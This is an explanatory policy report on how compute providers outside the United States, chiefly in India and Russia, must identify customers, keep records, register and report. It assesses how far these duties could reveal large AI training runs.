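# Identification and Reporting Rules for Compute Providers Outside the United States

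## What a compute provider can be required to know and report

A compute provider is a company that rents computing power to others. Providers range from small hosting firms with a few racks of servers to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba. Many governments now require these companies to identify their customers, keep records about them, register themselves or their buildings, and report certain facts to a ministry or regulator. India, Russia, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have rules of this kind. Most of the rules arose from concern about fraud, cybersecurity, electricity use or dependence on foreign suppliers, and few of the drafters had AI in mind.

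The rules still matter for AI. Developers train a large model by running a single calculation on thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that suit the arithmetic AI needs) for weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) says that training computation has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and that most developers cannot practically build and run their own data centres. They rent computing power instead, which makes the provider one of the few outsiders able to notice a training run while it is under way, although how much it can notice depends on what it is selling.

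### Ways of selling computing power

In the simplest arrangement, a company builds a data centre, fills it with its own computers and trains its own models there. A rule about customers doesn't apply because there are none, so anything the state learns must come from the company itself or from facts about the building.

In colocation, a customer installs its own computers in a data centre and rents space, power and cooling from the operator. The operator knows the tenant's company name, the electrical capacity in the contract and, from its meters, how much power the tenant draws. It cannot log in to the machines and may not know which chips they contain, though a tenant drawing several megawatts through densely packed, liquid-cooled cabinets is unlikely to be running ordinary web servers.

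Cloud providers know much more about what their customers use. The provider owns the computers, even if someone else owns the building, and customers rent all or part of a machine over the internet. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Because the provider bills by the hour for each chip, it knows the type and number of accelerators each customer rented and for how long. It usually also knows how it has connected them.

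A compute provider may know little about a customer's identity. Commenters told the US Commerce Department that American cloud companies collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) gives a fuller list that includes names and addresses. Both descriptions are probably right for different customers, since customers who rent thousands of accelerators rarely pay by credit card.

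Providers mostly cannot see their customers' code and data. Some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to do so. Allison and Triolo expect that providers would have to ask customers how they train and safety-test their models and whether hackers have ever broken into their systems, and rely on the answers.

When a reseller buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on, the provider sees one large account, and only the reseller deals with the person using the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities, in which case a court order served on the provider may reveal little more than the reseller's name. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and data-centre operators that they may now need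 information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

These arrangements can also be combined. A reseller may sell time on a cloud provider's machines, which are housed in a third company's colocation hall. The hall's operator then knows how many megawatts the machines draw, the cloud provider knows how many chip-hours are used (a chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour), and the reseller knows the customer's name. None of the three could tell a government on its own who is training what.

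### Five duties

Governments impose five main kinds of duty on these companies, and the biggest practical difference among them is where the information ends up.

| Duty | What it produces | Who holds the information | When the state receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the customer | A name, address and owner, checked to some standard | The provider | Usually only on request |
| Keep records | Identity files, payment details and connection logs, kept for a set period | The provider | Only on request |
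| Register the provider or facility | An entry on an official list | The registering authority | Automatically, at registration and when the facts change |
| Report incidents or operating figures | A notice of a breach or outage; periodic figures on energy and capacity | The provider or data-centre operator, then the authority | Automatically, after an event or on a schedule |
| Report AI training runs | A notice that a particular customer or developer is training a large model | The provider, partly on the customer's word, then the authority | Automatically, once a run meets the criteria |

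Customer identification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, comes from banking and can involve very different levels of effort. A provider can accept whatever name the customer types in, check the name against a passport or company registry, or trace the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control a company or hold a large share of it (the threshold in US practice is 25 percent). A shell company easily passes a registry check but has more trouble with an ownership check. Enforcement matters at least as much as the standard. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

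Records are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. An investigator who has traced an attack to a rented server can ask who was renting it that day, if the retention period has not expired and the law allows access to the record. The law can also stop a provider from volunteering information. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from the office of US congressman Josh Gottheimer, explains that American companies generally may not disclose customer content or records to the government, even when they suspect a foreign adversary of misusing their service. The bill it announces would let cloud providers report such suspicions voluntarily. A state that relies on stored records therefore needs to know which customer to ask about, and a training run that harms nobody gives it no reason to ask.

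Registration gives the state information from the start, but about the seller rather than the customer. A provider register lists companies permitted or known to supply a service. A facility register lists data centres, with details such as owner, location and size. An official could use a good facility register to identify buildings large enough to train a big model in, but it would not list their tenants.

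The state also receives incident reports and operating figures without having to request them, but these have a similar gap. Incident reports follow a breach or an outage, so a training run without either produces none. Operating figures usually cover a whole building for a whole year. If ten large tenants share a data centre, its energy return combines their use, and one tenant's three-month run cannot be picked out from the total.

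Only the training-run report is about AI development, and it is the hardest to produce. The provider has to know who the customer is, how much computation the customer is using and what the computation is for. Chip-hours measure the amount fairly well. The purpose is harder to determine, because running a finished model for millions of users (called inference) also takes large numbers of accelerators. Egan and Heim suggest that the type of cluster, the way its chips are networked and the pattern of hours tend to differ between training and inference, and a provider can see all of these without opening the customer's files. They also expect a kind of evasion seen in banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. A developer could likewise spread its work over several accounts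 or providers. A provider can look for linked accounts among its own customers, but catching a developer who uses several providers would require them to share information, which US antitrust law may restrict.

### The US proposal of January 2024

A proposed US rule combined customer identification with training-run reports, making it a useful reference point for rules elsewhere. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, would require US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep the records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. Providers would keep these records themselves for law enforcement requests. A provider that knew a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity would have 15 days to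 tell the Commerce Department. Its report would include the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the planned dates and the accelerator model. The same requirements would apply to foreign resellers through their US suppliers. If the machines were in another company's building, the company doing the training work would have to report, not the building's owner. The proposal set no size threshold and left the technical criteria to later rules.

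As far as the public record shows, the Commerce Department has not put the proposal into force. AGORA still listed it as proposed in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its training-run provisions. A draft House bill of January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would direct the department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, which suggests that they are not already required to. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, called the identification requirement an important step but advised the department to hold back the training-run provisions until allies had agreed to adopt complementary rules. Other commenters had warned in 2021 that the threat of account bans would send foreign customers to providers based outside the United States.

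Since 19 November 2026 the United States has had a different instrument in force, an export control that reaches providers abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement depends on the home country of the customer or its parent and on the capacity offered, whether or not the customer is training anything. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the chip supplier must obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, that raises a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. The government sees these records only if it asks for them or if somebody applies for a licence.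 The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the department has statutory authority for all of it, since the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant such authority, has not become law.

### A sample customer

One invented customer makes it possible to compare very different rules on the same facts. Suppose that a foreign company rents 4,096 accelerators from a cloud provider for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. The company's software gets 40% of that peak on average, which is ordinary for a large training run, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total comes to:

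4,096 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with all of it would be somewhat smaller by this measure than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25. It would be far smaller than the largest models of 2026.

The power follows from the hardware. An accelerator with this peak speed resembles Nvidia's H100, which comes in servers of eight that draw up to about 10.2 kilowatts each. The customer needs 512 of those servers:

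512 × 10.2 kW ≈ 5,200 kW, or roughly 5 MW

That is the IT load, or electrical power for computing equipment, that the data centre must have available. Cooling requires additional power. Over the 90 days, the servers would use at most about 11 gigawatt-hours. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a customer with 2026 hardware could do the same amount of computation with less power.

The provider's invoice lists 4,096 accelerators for 2,160 hours, or about 8.8 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim describe the accumulated FLOP as "easily identifiable" from such billing data. That is true of the maximum, which is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP if every chip runs at peak speed throughout. The actual total depends on the 40% utilization rate, which is not on the invoice. A provider that assumed a rate between 30% and 50% would estimate a total between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

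A customer that trained ten models of a tenth the size, or that trained nothing and spent the three months answering chatbot queries, would receive the same invoice. If the company rented 1,024 accelerators from each of four providers, each provider would see about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Splitting a single training run this way would slow it somewhat, since machines in four separate data centres cannot exchange data as fast as machines in one.

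## India: customer records kept for five years

Since 2022 India has required compute providers to keep records on every customer. The requirement comes from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), dated 28 April. CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is the national agency for cybersecurity incidents and is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It said it issued the directions because companies sometimes did not have the information it needed to investigate incidents, or could not readily produce it. The Internet Society's *Strengthening the Internet* (2022) counts 1.4 million incidents in India in 2021 and 212,000 in the first two months of 2022.

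### The customer file

The record-keeping clause applies to data centres, cloud providers, sellers of virtual private servers and VPN companies. A virtual private server is a rented share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. A VPN relays its users' traffic through its own servers, so that a website sees the VPN's internet address (IP address) and not the user's. All of these companies must record:

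1. the customer's validated name
2. the period of hire, with dates
3. the IP addresses allotted to the customer or in use by it
4. the email address, IP address and time stamp from the customer's registration
5. the purpose of hiring the service
6. the customer's validated address and contact numbers
7. the customer's "ownership pattern"

The provider must keep a customer's file for five years after the customer's registration ends, or longer if another law requires it. A company that rented servers from 2023 to 2028 would stay on file until 2033.

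Because data centres are on the list, a colocation operator has to keep records on its tenants. The directions have no clause on resale, so a cloud provider would presumably record only the reseller. The reseller would then keep its own records on the end user if it also counts as a cloud provider.

For the hypothetical customer with 4,096 accelerators, the file would show the company's name and address, the 90-day rental period, some IP addresses and the company's stated purpose. It would not show the number or type of accelerators rented, so nobody could use it to estimate the FLOP.

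Purpose is the only item that concerns how the computers will be used. Neither the directions nor CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (May 2022) set categories for it or specify a level of detail. The provider must register "accurate information", but the word "validated" applies only to names, addresses and contact numbers. A developer who gives the purpose as "data analysis" therefore appears to break no rule.

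Under the FAQs, a provider records a customer's "ownership pattern" by noting whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, an association or a company, and adding brief particulars of its key managers. The provider does not have to identify beneficial owners, so a shell company could supply all of this without revealing who controls it.

### What "validated" means

The directions do not define "validated". They end with an annex headed "KYC Requirements", and a reader could easily assume that cloud providers must collect the documents it lists. These are passports, driving licences, voter cards and proof of an Aadhaar number, the 12-digit number in India's national identity system. For business customers, the annex calls for the documents that banks collect under the Reserve Bank of India's due diligence rules.

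The annex belongs to the clause that refers to it, which requires cryptocurrency exchanges and other virtual-asset firms to keep customer identification and transaction records for five years. The clause on cloud providers and data centres does not mention the annex.

In a May FAQ answer about the scope of the directions, CERT-In lists cloud providers and data centres alongside virtual-asset firms as companies "maintaining KYC records", which supports the wider reading. But nothing in the FAQs requires a cloud provider to ask for a passport or use the annex, and according to a note at the front, they are not a legal document. The narrower reading, under which a cloud provider must check names, addresses and contact numbers but can choose how, fits the text better. CERT-In may have said more later, since the government press notice reproduced by Legality Simplified (2022) announced an additional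 set of FAQs in June.

The same notice, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022), issued on 27 June, gave providers of every size until 25 September 2022 to start validating names, addresses and contact numbers. Micro, small and medium-sized firms had until the same date to comply with the directions as a whole. For larger providers, the other five items took effect in June as planned.

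The Indian cloud provider E2E Networks validates Indian customers by checking the identity of at least one contact on each account. It told customers that a contact had to pass this check by 31 December 2022. The contact enters an Aadhaar number and a one-time code, and a verification company confirms the details through DigiLocker, the government's digital document service. The account's administrator can nominate any user to do this. According to E2E Networks' *FAQs*, at least one user's Aadhaar must remain linked to the account.

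Validation ties a real person to the account, which is more than an email address and a credit card do. But it checks the person and not the company, so a junior engineer could complete it for a firm renting thousands of accelerators. The directions also do not expressly ban serving a customer who fails validation, whereas Russia forbids hosting providers from serving unidentified customers.

### Incident reports, logs and orders

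The remaining duties apply to almost every kind of company, including compute providers. A company must report a listed cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or hearing of it from someone else. The list has twenty types of incident, twice as many as the earlier rules, according to Mondaq's *Unwinding CERT-In's Directions on Cyber Security Practices and Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. The last type covers attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI and machine-learning systems.

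A cloud provider would therefore have to report hackers who broke into a customer's training cluster or stole the finished model, even if its contract with the customer promised confidentiality.

CERT-In softened the deadline in the FAQs by letting a company send what it knows within six hours and the rest within a reasonable time. The six-hour limit also applies only to incidents that meet certain criteria, such as data breaches, large-scale intrusions, severe attacks on public infrastructure and threats to human safety. An analysis published by Conventus Law (2022) pointed out that these relaxations lack the force of law and that officials might not apply them uniformly. It suggested that CERT-In set impact thresholds below which companies need not report incidents.

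Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) gives official totals of 1.15 million incidents known to CERT-In for 2023, 1.87 million for 2024 and about 2.4 million for 2025. The totals do not show how many came from six-hour reports. The 2023 figure is lower than the 2021 figure, so if the counts are comparable, the new duty did not lead to an immediate jump.

Companies must also keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, and hand them over with an incident report or when CERT-In orders it. The FAQs list firewall, web server, login and application logs as examples. These logs help trace an intruder but would reveal little about what a cluster was computing. Companies can also delete them much sooner than customer records, so logs from the first day of a 90-day training run could be gone about three months after the run ended.

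The directions require companies to keep these logs in India. The FAQs allow storage abroad as long as the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time, but the next answer tells service providers with users in India to maintain "logs and records of financial transactions in Indian jurisdiction". Conventus Law interprets this to mean that logs may be stored abroad but financial records must stay in India, and notes that the FAQs are only advisory. A company that stores its logs abroad is therefore relying on an exception that is not in the directions.

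CERT-In's power to demand information is the widest part of the scheme. To respond to incidents, or to take protective and preventive action related to them, CERT-In can order a company to supply information in a set format and by a set time, "up to and including near real-time". The order can cover more than the seven items in the customer file. On a broad reading of "preventive", CERT-In could ask a cloud provider which customers are renting more than a thousand accelerators, if it could link the request to a cyber threat. The FAQs suggest a narrower power. They describe case-by-case requests after incidents, with no standing arrangement, and allow only officers of Deputy Secretary rank or above to request logs.

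CERT-In has since added guidance on AI, all of it about security. Its June 2026 guidelines for technology vendors, including cloud providers, reaffirm the duty to report incidents within six hours, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy, AI, And Technology Newsletter* (2026). Mondaq's *CERT-In's New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines* explains that vendors must also tell CERT-In and every affected Indian customer immediately about any serious vulnerability in their products, even if nobody has exploited it yet. In November, CERT-In issued guidelines for auditing the security of companies' AI systems. These again call for reporting incidents within six hours and keeping logs for 180 days, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026)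 noted that the November guidelines name no legal basis, start date or penalty.

### The VPN companies leave

The strongest resistance came from VPN companies, many of which promise to keep no logs. (Companies that run a VPN only for their own staff are exempt from the customer-file duty.) Proton VPN, NordVPN, ExpressVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India and began routing Indian traffic through Singapore, according to The Indian Express' *Government looks at stricter rules for VPN providers* (2026). Proton called the directions an "invasive mass surveillance law". *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?* (Vatsa, 2026) adds Private Internet Access to the companies that removed their servers. Some of these companies still offer "virtual" Indian servers, which are in another country but give the user an Indian IP address.

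Whether these companies are breaking the rules depends on whether the duty to keep customer records applies outside India. A senior official told The Indian Express in July 2026 that they had "simply refused to comply", but their withdrawal makes sense only if the duty does not apply abroad. According to the FAQs' answer on foreign firms, the directions apply to any entity "in the matter of cyber incidents and cyber security incidents". This wording clearly covers incident reports, but it is unclear whether it covers customer records.

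The penalty has the same limitation. In 2022 it was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both, and CERT-In promised to use it only where non-compliance was deliberate. The fine is trivial for a large company, and the threat of prison has little force against a company with no staff in India. This probably explains why officials described a plan for a new legal framework in July 2026. It could require VPN companies to open Indian offices and appoint compliance officers, and local employees could face jail terms.

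Cloud providers cannot leave India as easily as VPN companies can, because a hall full of accelerators is far more expensive to replace than a VPN server, but their customers can go elsewhere more easily. A developer who did not want an Indian provider to keep records on them could rent the same 4,096 accelerators in Singapore, though the connection would be slower and the price might be higher.

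### Privacy, cost and legal power

Critics first objected to collecting so much data about people not suspected of any wrongdoing. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) reported a call to drop the requirement to link identities to IP addresses, and quoted a blogger who asked what the point of a VPN would be under such a requirement. The Leaflet doubted that keeping data for five years after a customer leaves would improve security.

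The government replied that investigators cannot trace an offender if the provider has no information about him. In NDTV's *Appoint Compliance Officials*, officials say that they seek subscriber information only in lawful investigations and do not want to monitor ordinary users. This addresses the fear of routine surveillance under present practice, but it does not narrow the power to issue orders, and the promise of case-by-case requests is in non-binding FAQs.

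The digital-rights group SFLC.in questioned whether CERT-In would use the information it received. It said the agency had taken no action after large data breaches at Air India, the grocery service Big Basket and Domino's.

The directions put small providers at the greatest risk. SnTHostings, an Indian seller of hosting, virtual servers and VPNs, first asked the ministry to recall the directions, arguing that they forced it to put its own users under surveillance, according to *SnTHosting urges MeitY to withdraw CERT-In directions* (2022) by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group that helped with the request. The foundation later called the directions an "existential crisis" for the company in *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting's challenge to legality of CERT-In's Directions*. CERT-In's main concession to small firms was the extension to September, which gave them 90 more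 days to comply but left the requirements unchanged.

SnTHostings then went to the Delhi High Court, in a case that Bar and Bench lists as *SNTHostings v. Union of India*. On 28 September 2022 the court gave CERT-In four weeks to reply, according to Inc42's *SnTHostings Sues Indian Govt, Challenges Legality Of VPN Rules*. The government argued in its affidavit that hostile states and criminals could exploit total anonymity, and that keeping subscribers' names and addresses would not change the nature of a VPN. It also said the information was not sensitive, according to Inc42's *VPNs Prone To Misuse, Info Sought Under CERT-In Directives Not Sensitive*. That last claim is weak for VPN customers, who pay so that nobody can connect their names with their online addresses, but stronger for companies that rent servers, which usually give suppliers their names anyway.

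Whether CERT-In had the legal power to require these records is a closer question. Section 70B lets it give directions to carry out its listed functions, such as collecting information on cyber incidents and coordinating the response. Keeping a file on every customer is only loosely connected to those functions, since most customers will never be involved in an incident. The government can answer that nobody can create such a file after an incident, so an agency charged with analysing incidents has to make companies prepare for them. The statute also gives CERT-In a role in prevention, but through guidelines and advisories, which are not ordinarily binding. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and CERT-In's *Advisories* page still listed the directions in late November 2026.

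The government's reasons have widened since 2022, when it wanted to trace cyber incidents. By July 2026 its main concern about VPNs was that people were using them to reach apps and websites it had blocked. It had issued more than 24,000 blocking orders in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. In April 2026 the ministry ordered VPN companies to block banned gambling and prediction-market sites, Vatsa reports. The ministry is also considering a rule that would require intermediaries (companies that store or carry other people's data) to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

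## Russia: registered hosting providers and identified customers

Russia requires a company to be on an official list before it can sell computing power, and to serve only customers who have proved their identity. India lets any company sell computing power as long as it keeps files on its customers. Both Russian requirements come from Law 406-FZ, which President Putin signed on 31 July 2023. The law, Государственная Дума's *Федеральный закон от 31 июля 2023 г. № 406-ФЗ* (2023), adds an article on "hosting providers" to Russia's 2006 information law and does not mention AI.

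### Notice, register and removal

A company first notifies Roskomnadzor, the regulator for media, communications and the internet, that it rents out computing power. Roskomnadzor then enters the company in the provider register. Firms already in business had until 15 December 2023 to notify the regulator. The register is public, and a foreign company can join it only if it has a branch, representative office or subsidiary in Russia (Rumyantsev, 2024, *Russia Introduced New Requirements For Hosting Providers*).

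The provider must also protect its systems to a standard that the Ministry of Digital Development sets in agreement with the FSB, Russia's security service. It must connect to the state system for detecting cyberattacks and use the national domain name system, according to CNews' *Провайдеры просят власти смягчить правила верификации иностранцев* (2026).

A hosting provider must also equip its machines for SORM, the technical system that the FSB and other investigative agencies use for surveillance. Under the law, the ministry and the agencies set the specifications, and the provider must help keep the agencies' methods secret. In Russia's telephone networks, SORM lets the FSB access calls without going through the operator. If the version for hosting providers works the same way, officials don't have to send the provider a request, and the provider cannot tell which customers they are watching.

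It is less clear what SORM could reveal about a training run. Equipment on the provider's internet connection could record when a customer connected and how much data they transferred. But most of the traffic in a training run passes between the accelerators and never leaves the building.

Providers pay for this equipment, though figures for its cost alone are hard to find. Nikita Tsaplin, head of the hosting company RUVDS, said that more expensive memory and storage, higher VAT and SORM had together raised the price of services by more than 30%, according to The Insider (2026).

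When Roskomnadzor finds a breach, or hears of one from the ministry or a security agency, it orders the provider to correct it. The provider has at most ten working days to do so and report what it has done. If it fails to do either, Roskomnadzor has grounds to remove it from the register. Since 1 February 2024 the law has banned unlisted companies from providing hosting, so a provider that is removed must close its hosting business. The law itself sets no fines for hosting providers.

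The register had 566 entries in April 2026, according to The Insider, and 584 on 8 July, according to *Провайдерам садятся на хост* (2026) in the business daily Коммерсантъ. The increase is net of any removals, so it does not show how often Roskomnadzor uses its main sanction, removal from the register.

Since 1 September 2024, state and municipal bodies have had to use providers from a separate list that the government approves. These providers must be under Russian control, keep their machines in Russia and already be on Roskomnadzor's register.

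### Which companies the law covers

The law defines hosting as providing computing power for placing information in a system that is permanently connected to the internet. Rumyantsev concludes that this covers cloud hosting and virtual servers but, on a literal reading, not colocation. Officials had published no guidance on this by May 2024. If Rumyantsev is right, the operator of a Russian data centre does not have to identify a developer that installs thousands of its own accelerators there under this law.

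Large cloud providers evidently expect the rules to apply to them, since Yandex Cloud, VK Cloud, Cloud.ru and Selectel all took part in the ministry's 2026 talks on customer identification. But the definition of hosting was written for websites and online services, so it fits model training awkwardly. A provider that rented out a cluster over a private line, with no internet connection, could argue that it was not hosting anything.

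### How customers prove who they are

Government Decree 2011 of 29 November 2023 sets the methods hosting providers may use to identify customers. CNews lists six methods that were in use in July 2026, when the ministry proposed to keep only three.

| Method | Who has checked the identity | July 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account on the state identity system, which people also use to log in to the Gosuslugi public services portal | The state | Keep |
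| State biometric system | The state | Keep |
| Qualified electronic signature | The issuer of the signature | Drop |
| Passport or other identity document | The provider | Keep, but only for a visit in person |
| Payment from an account at a Russian bank | The bank | Drop |
| Login through the provider's own system or another company's, if a Russian legal entity controls it | The company running the system | Drop |

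Other accounts divide the methods differently, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that more routes are open. Frank Media's *Минцифры обсудит усиление контроля за «замаскированными» VPN* (2026) lists the national fast-payment system separately from other banking methods. Rumyantsev adds the registration documents of a Russian company and payments from banks elsewhere in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Kazakhstan and Belarus.

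Identification by payment requires little from the customer. At the hosting company Ru-Center, a customer can pay any amount by bank card or fast payment, and the cardholder's name must match the name on the contract, according to Rucenter's *Identification of hosting owners*. The provider relies on the bank to have verified the cardholder's identity. This works well against invented names but poorly when someone uses a borrowed or stolen card.

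A foreign company that wants 4,096 accelerators for 90 days will struggle to pass identification if it has no Russian subsidiary, electronic signature or suitable bank account. Rumyantsev says foreign IT companies have to buy hosting through local representatives or intermediaries. The provider would then identify only the intermediary, as it would with a reseller.

Even when the developer signs the contract itself, Russian law does not require the provider to record or report the number of accelerators or their purpose, whereas India requires a stated purpose.

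### The plan to leave three methods

The ministry first tried to make Gosuslugi the only method in 2023, but accepted the alternatives after the industry objected. Коммерсантъ reported that it returned to the idea in July 2026 because it wants every dedicated IP address linked to a specific user with a verified account. Alexander Obukhov, head of Rostelecom's cloud company Turbo Oblako, supported the aim, saying that any method that guarantees a real user helps against phishing and fraud. Turbo Oblako already uses Gosuslugi voluntarily, and Obukhov called the integration costs affordable for the market. Runity, which owns Ru-Center and Reg.ru, estimated its own initial costs at 5 million roubles or more.

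The ministry presented the three-method version at a meeting on 10 July. A week later it met providers again, together with the FSB and Roskomnadzor. The providers asked for separate treatment of foreign customers, who make up 5–15% of customers depending on the provider, according to CNews. Most are companies from countries that Russia considers friendly. Under the providers' proposal, foreign individuals would keep all the existing methods. Foreign companies would choose between an electronic signature, an office visit, the state identity system and state biometrics, so the main request for companies was to keep the electronic signature.

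Two company heads estimated how many customers stricter identification would drive away, and their figures cover different groups:

- Tsaplin of RUVDS put 20–35% of individual customers at risk in the first year. This group includes independent developers and students. He expected large corporate customers to take the change neutrally, because they already have formal contracts.
- Andrei Kuzmichev of Ru-Center warned that Russian hosts could lose 25–35% of their whole customer base if everyone had to use the state identity system or biometrics, Frank Media reported.

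The estimates are compatible only if individuals make up at least 71% of customers. Tsaplin expects companies to stay, so with a smaller share of individuals, even the top of his range would not produce a 25% loss of all customers. Losing every foreign customer would not be enough to reach 25% either. Both men also run businesses that would lose revenue.

By Runity's count, more than 420,000 customers had chosen the state system by early July, about 28,000 of them since the start of the month. This suggests that many customers don't mind it. Some may have chosen it because of their domain names rather than their servers, since Runity sells both and a similar rule for domains was about to start.

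For AI, which customers leave matters more than what share of them do. Students and hobbyists rent small servers, so their departure would barely change the amount of rented computing power that Russian providers can account for. Losing a foreign developer that rents a large cluster would change it more. One participant in the July talks warned that foreign hosts accept Russian bank cards or cryptocurrency, install no SORM equipment and give Roskomnadzor no information. Stricter identification could therefore leave the state knowing less about the customers who move abroad.

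In August the discussion turned to treating customers differently depending on how they had identified themselves. If officials found banned VPN infrastructure on an account verified only by phone, email or bank card, the provider might have to suspend it within 30 minutes. For customers with state identification or a company contract, the provider would first contact them and give them a chance to fix the problem. Vladimir Lapin, who heads the network software company VAS Experts, objected that companies lease and transfer IP addresses, so a penalty could hit a business that had done nothing wrong.

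As far as the public record shows, the government had not cut the list to three methods by early December 2026. Russia now checks domain owners more strictly than it checks customers who rent servers. Since 1 September, owners of .ru, .рф and .su domains have had to identify themselves through Gosuslugi every year, according to Клерк.ру's *Минцифры предложило порядок отключения доменов .ru, .рф и .su по требованию Роскомнадзора*.

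### Customers that hosts must turn away

Law 210-FZ of 26 June 2026 bars hosting providers from serving the owners of websites, information systems or software that give access to resources blocked in Russia, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Anti-Fraud 2.0* (2026). The ban took effect when the law was published. Antipov's *Паспорт, цель аренды и допрос с пристрастием* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering only owners who have failed in their legal duty to keep users away from blocked sites.

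Before the law passed, Tsaplin said it would turn hosts from technical intermediaries into controllers. Previously, a host could ignore what was happening on a rented server until someone complained. According to The Insider, Igor Bederov, a specialist in technology-related offences, expected that hosts would have to consult a blacklist and check whether customers were obeying Roskomnadzor's orders, and said most lacked both the procedures and the technology.

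The ministry's next bill, known as Antifraud 3.0, would create such a blacklist, a register of offending owners kept by Roskomnadzor. Russian hosts could not serve an owner for a year after the owner was added. Before providing a physical or virtual server, a host would have to identify the customer, ask what the server is for and check the register.

CNews' *По VPN в России нанесен удар* (2026) reported that hosting a tool for reaching blocked sites would automatically put a customer on the register. Antipov says installing a VPN or proxy would not be enough, because the owner must also have broken the rules on blocked sites. Ordinary corporate VPNs for a fixed group of staff are exempt from those rules.

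The question about purpose is the part of the bill most relevant to AI. If a developer answered "training a language model", the host would learn something that the current rules do not require it to ask. But Antipov describes only a duty to ask, not to verify the answer or send it to the state, so a vague or false answer might go unnoticed, as in India.

Hosts would also have to disconnect customers at the request of investigative agencies or critical infrastructure operators if this was necessary to counter a cyberattack, according to Хакер's *Минцифры разработало третий пакет мер для борьбы с мошенничеством* (2026). In Клерк.ру's *Эксперт о проекте «Антифрод 3.0»* (2026), Mikhail Azhgirevich, an anti-corruption expert accredited by the justice ministry, criticizes this as too vague because the bill does not say how much evidence is needed, how quickly the host must act, or how the customer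 is told and gets the service back. A company could lose its cluster partway through a training run without a clear way to appeal.

Azhgirevich also criticised a plan to exempt inspections of hosting providers from the general law on state control and let a government decree set the procedure. He accepted that this was permissible, but wanted the law itself to set the grounds for an inspection and a right of appeal.

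The public consultation ran from 30 September to 15 October 2026. The published draft would take effect on 1 March 2028, though Parliament could change it. It was still a draft on 17 November, when УрБК's *Банки предупредили о росте затрат до 30% на смс-рассылку* (2026) reported banks' objections to another part of it.

### A voluntary register of data centres

Russia has a separate register for data centres. Law 244-FZ of 23 July 2025 required the Ministry of Digital Development to create it, and Government Decree 1932 of 28 November 2025 set the rules. Both took effect on 1 March 2026, according to CNews' *РТК-ЦОД вошел в число первых участников реестра ЦОД Минцифры России* (2026). The law defines a data centre as buildings or premises, with their utility systems, for equipment that processes or stores data. It also bans cryptocurrency mining in data centres.

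The register gives the state much less control over how data centres operate than the law firm Pepeliaev Group expected when the law passed (*The law regulating the operations of data centres has been adopted*, 2025). Joining is voluntary and brings no tax breaks or state support, and entries are not public, according to ServerNews' *«Медведково-2», флагманский объект РТК-ЦОД, вошёл в реестр дата-центров Минцифры России*. An operator can therefore keep a large site out of official view by not applying.

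The operators who do join seem to want a mark of quality. The ministry places each site in one of four reliability classes, A to D, based on its backup systems, physical security, fire protection and communications lines, according to Ведомости's *Дата-центры классифицируют по надежности* (2026). A class A site must keep running if any single component of its main engineering systems fails. The criteria don't cover accelerators or how customers use them.

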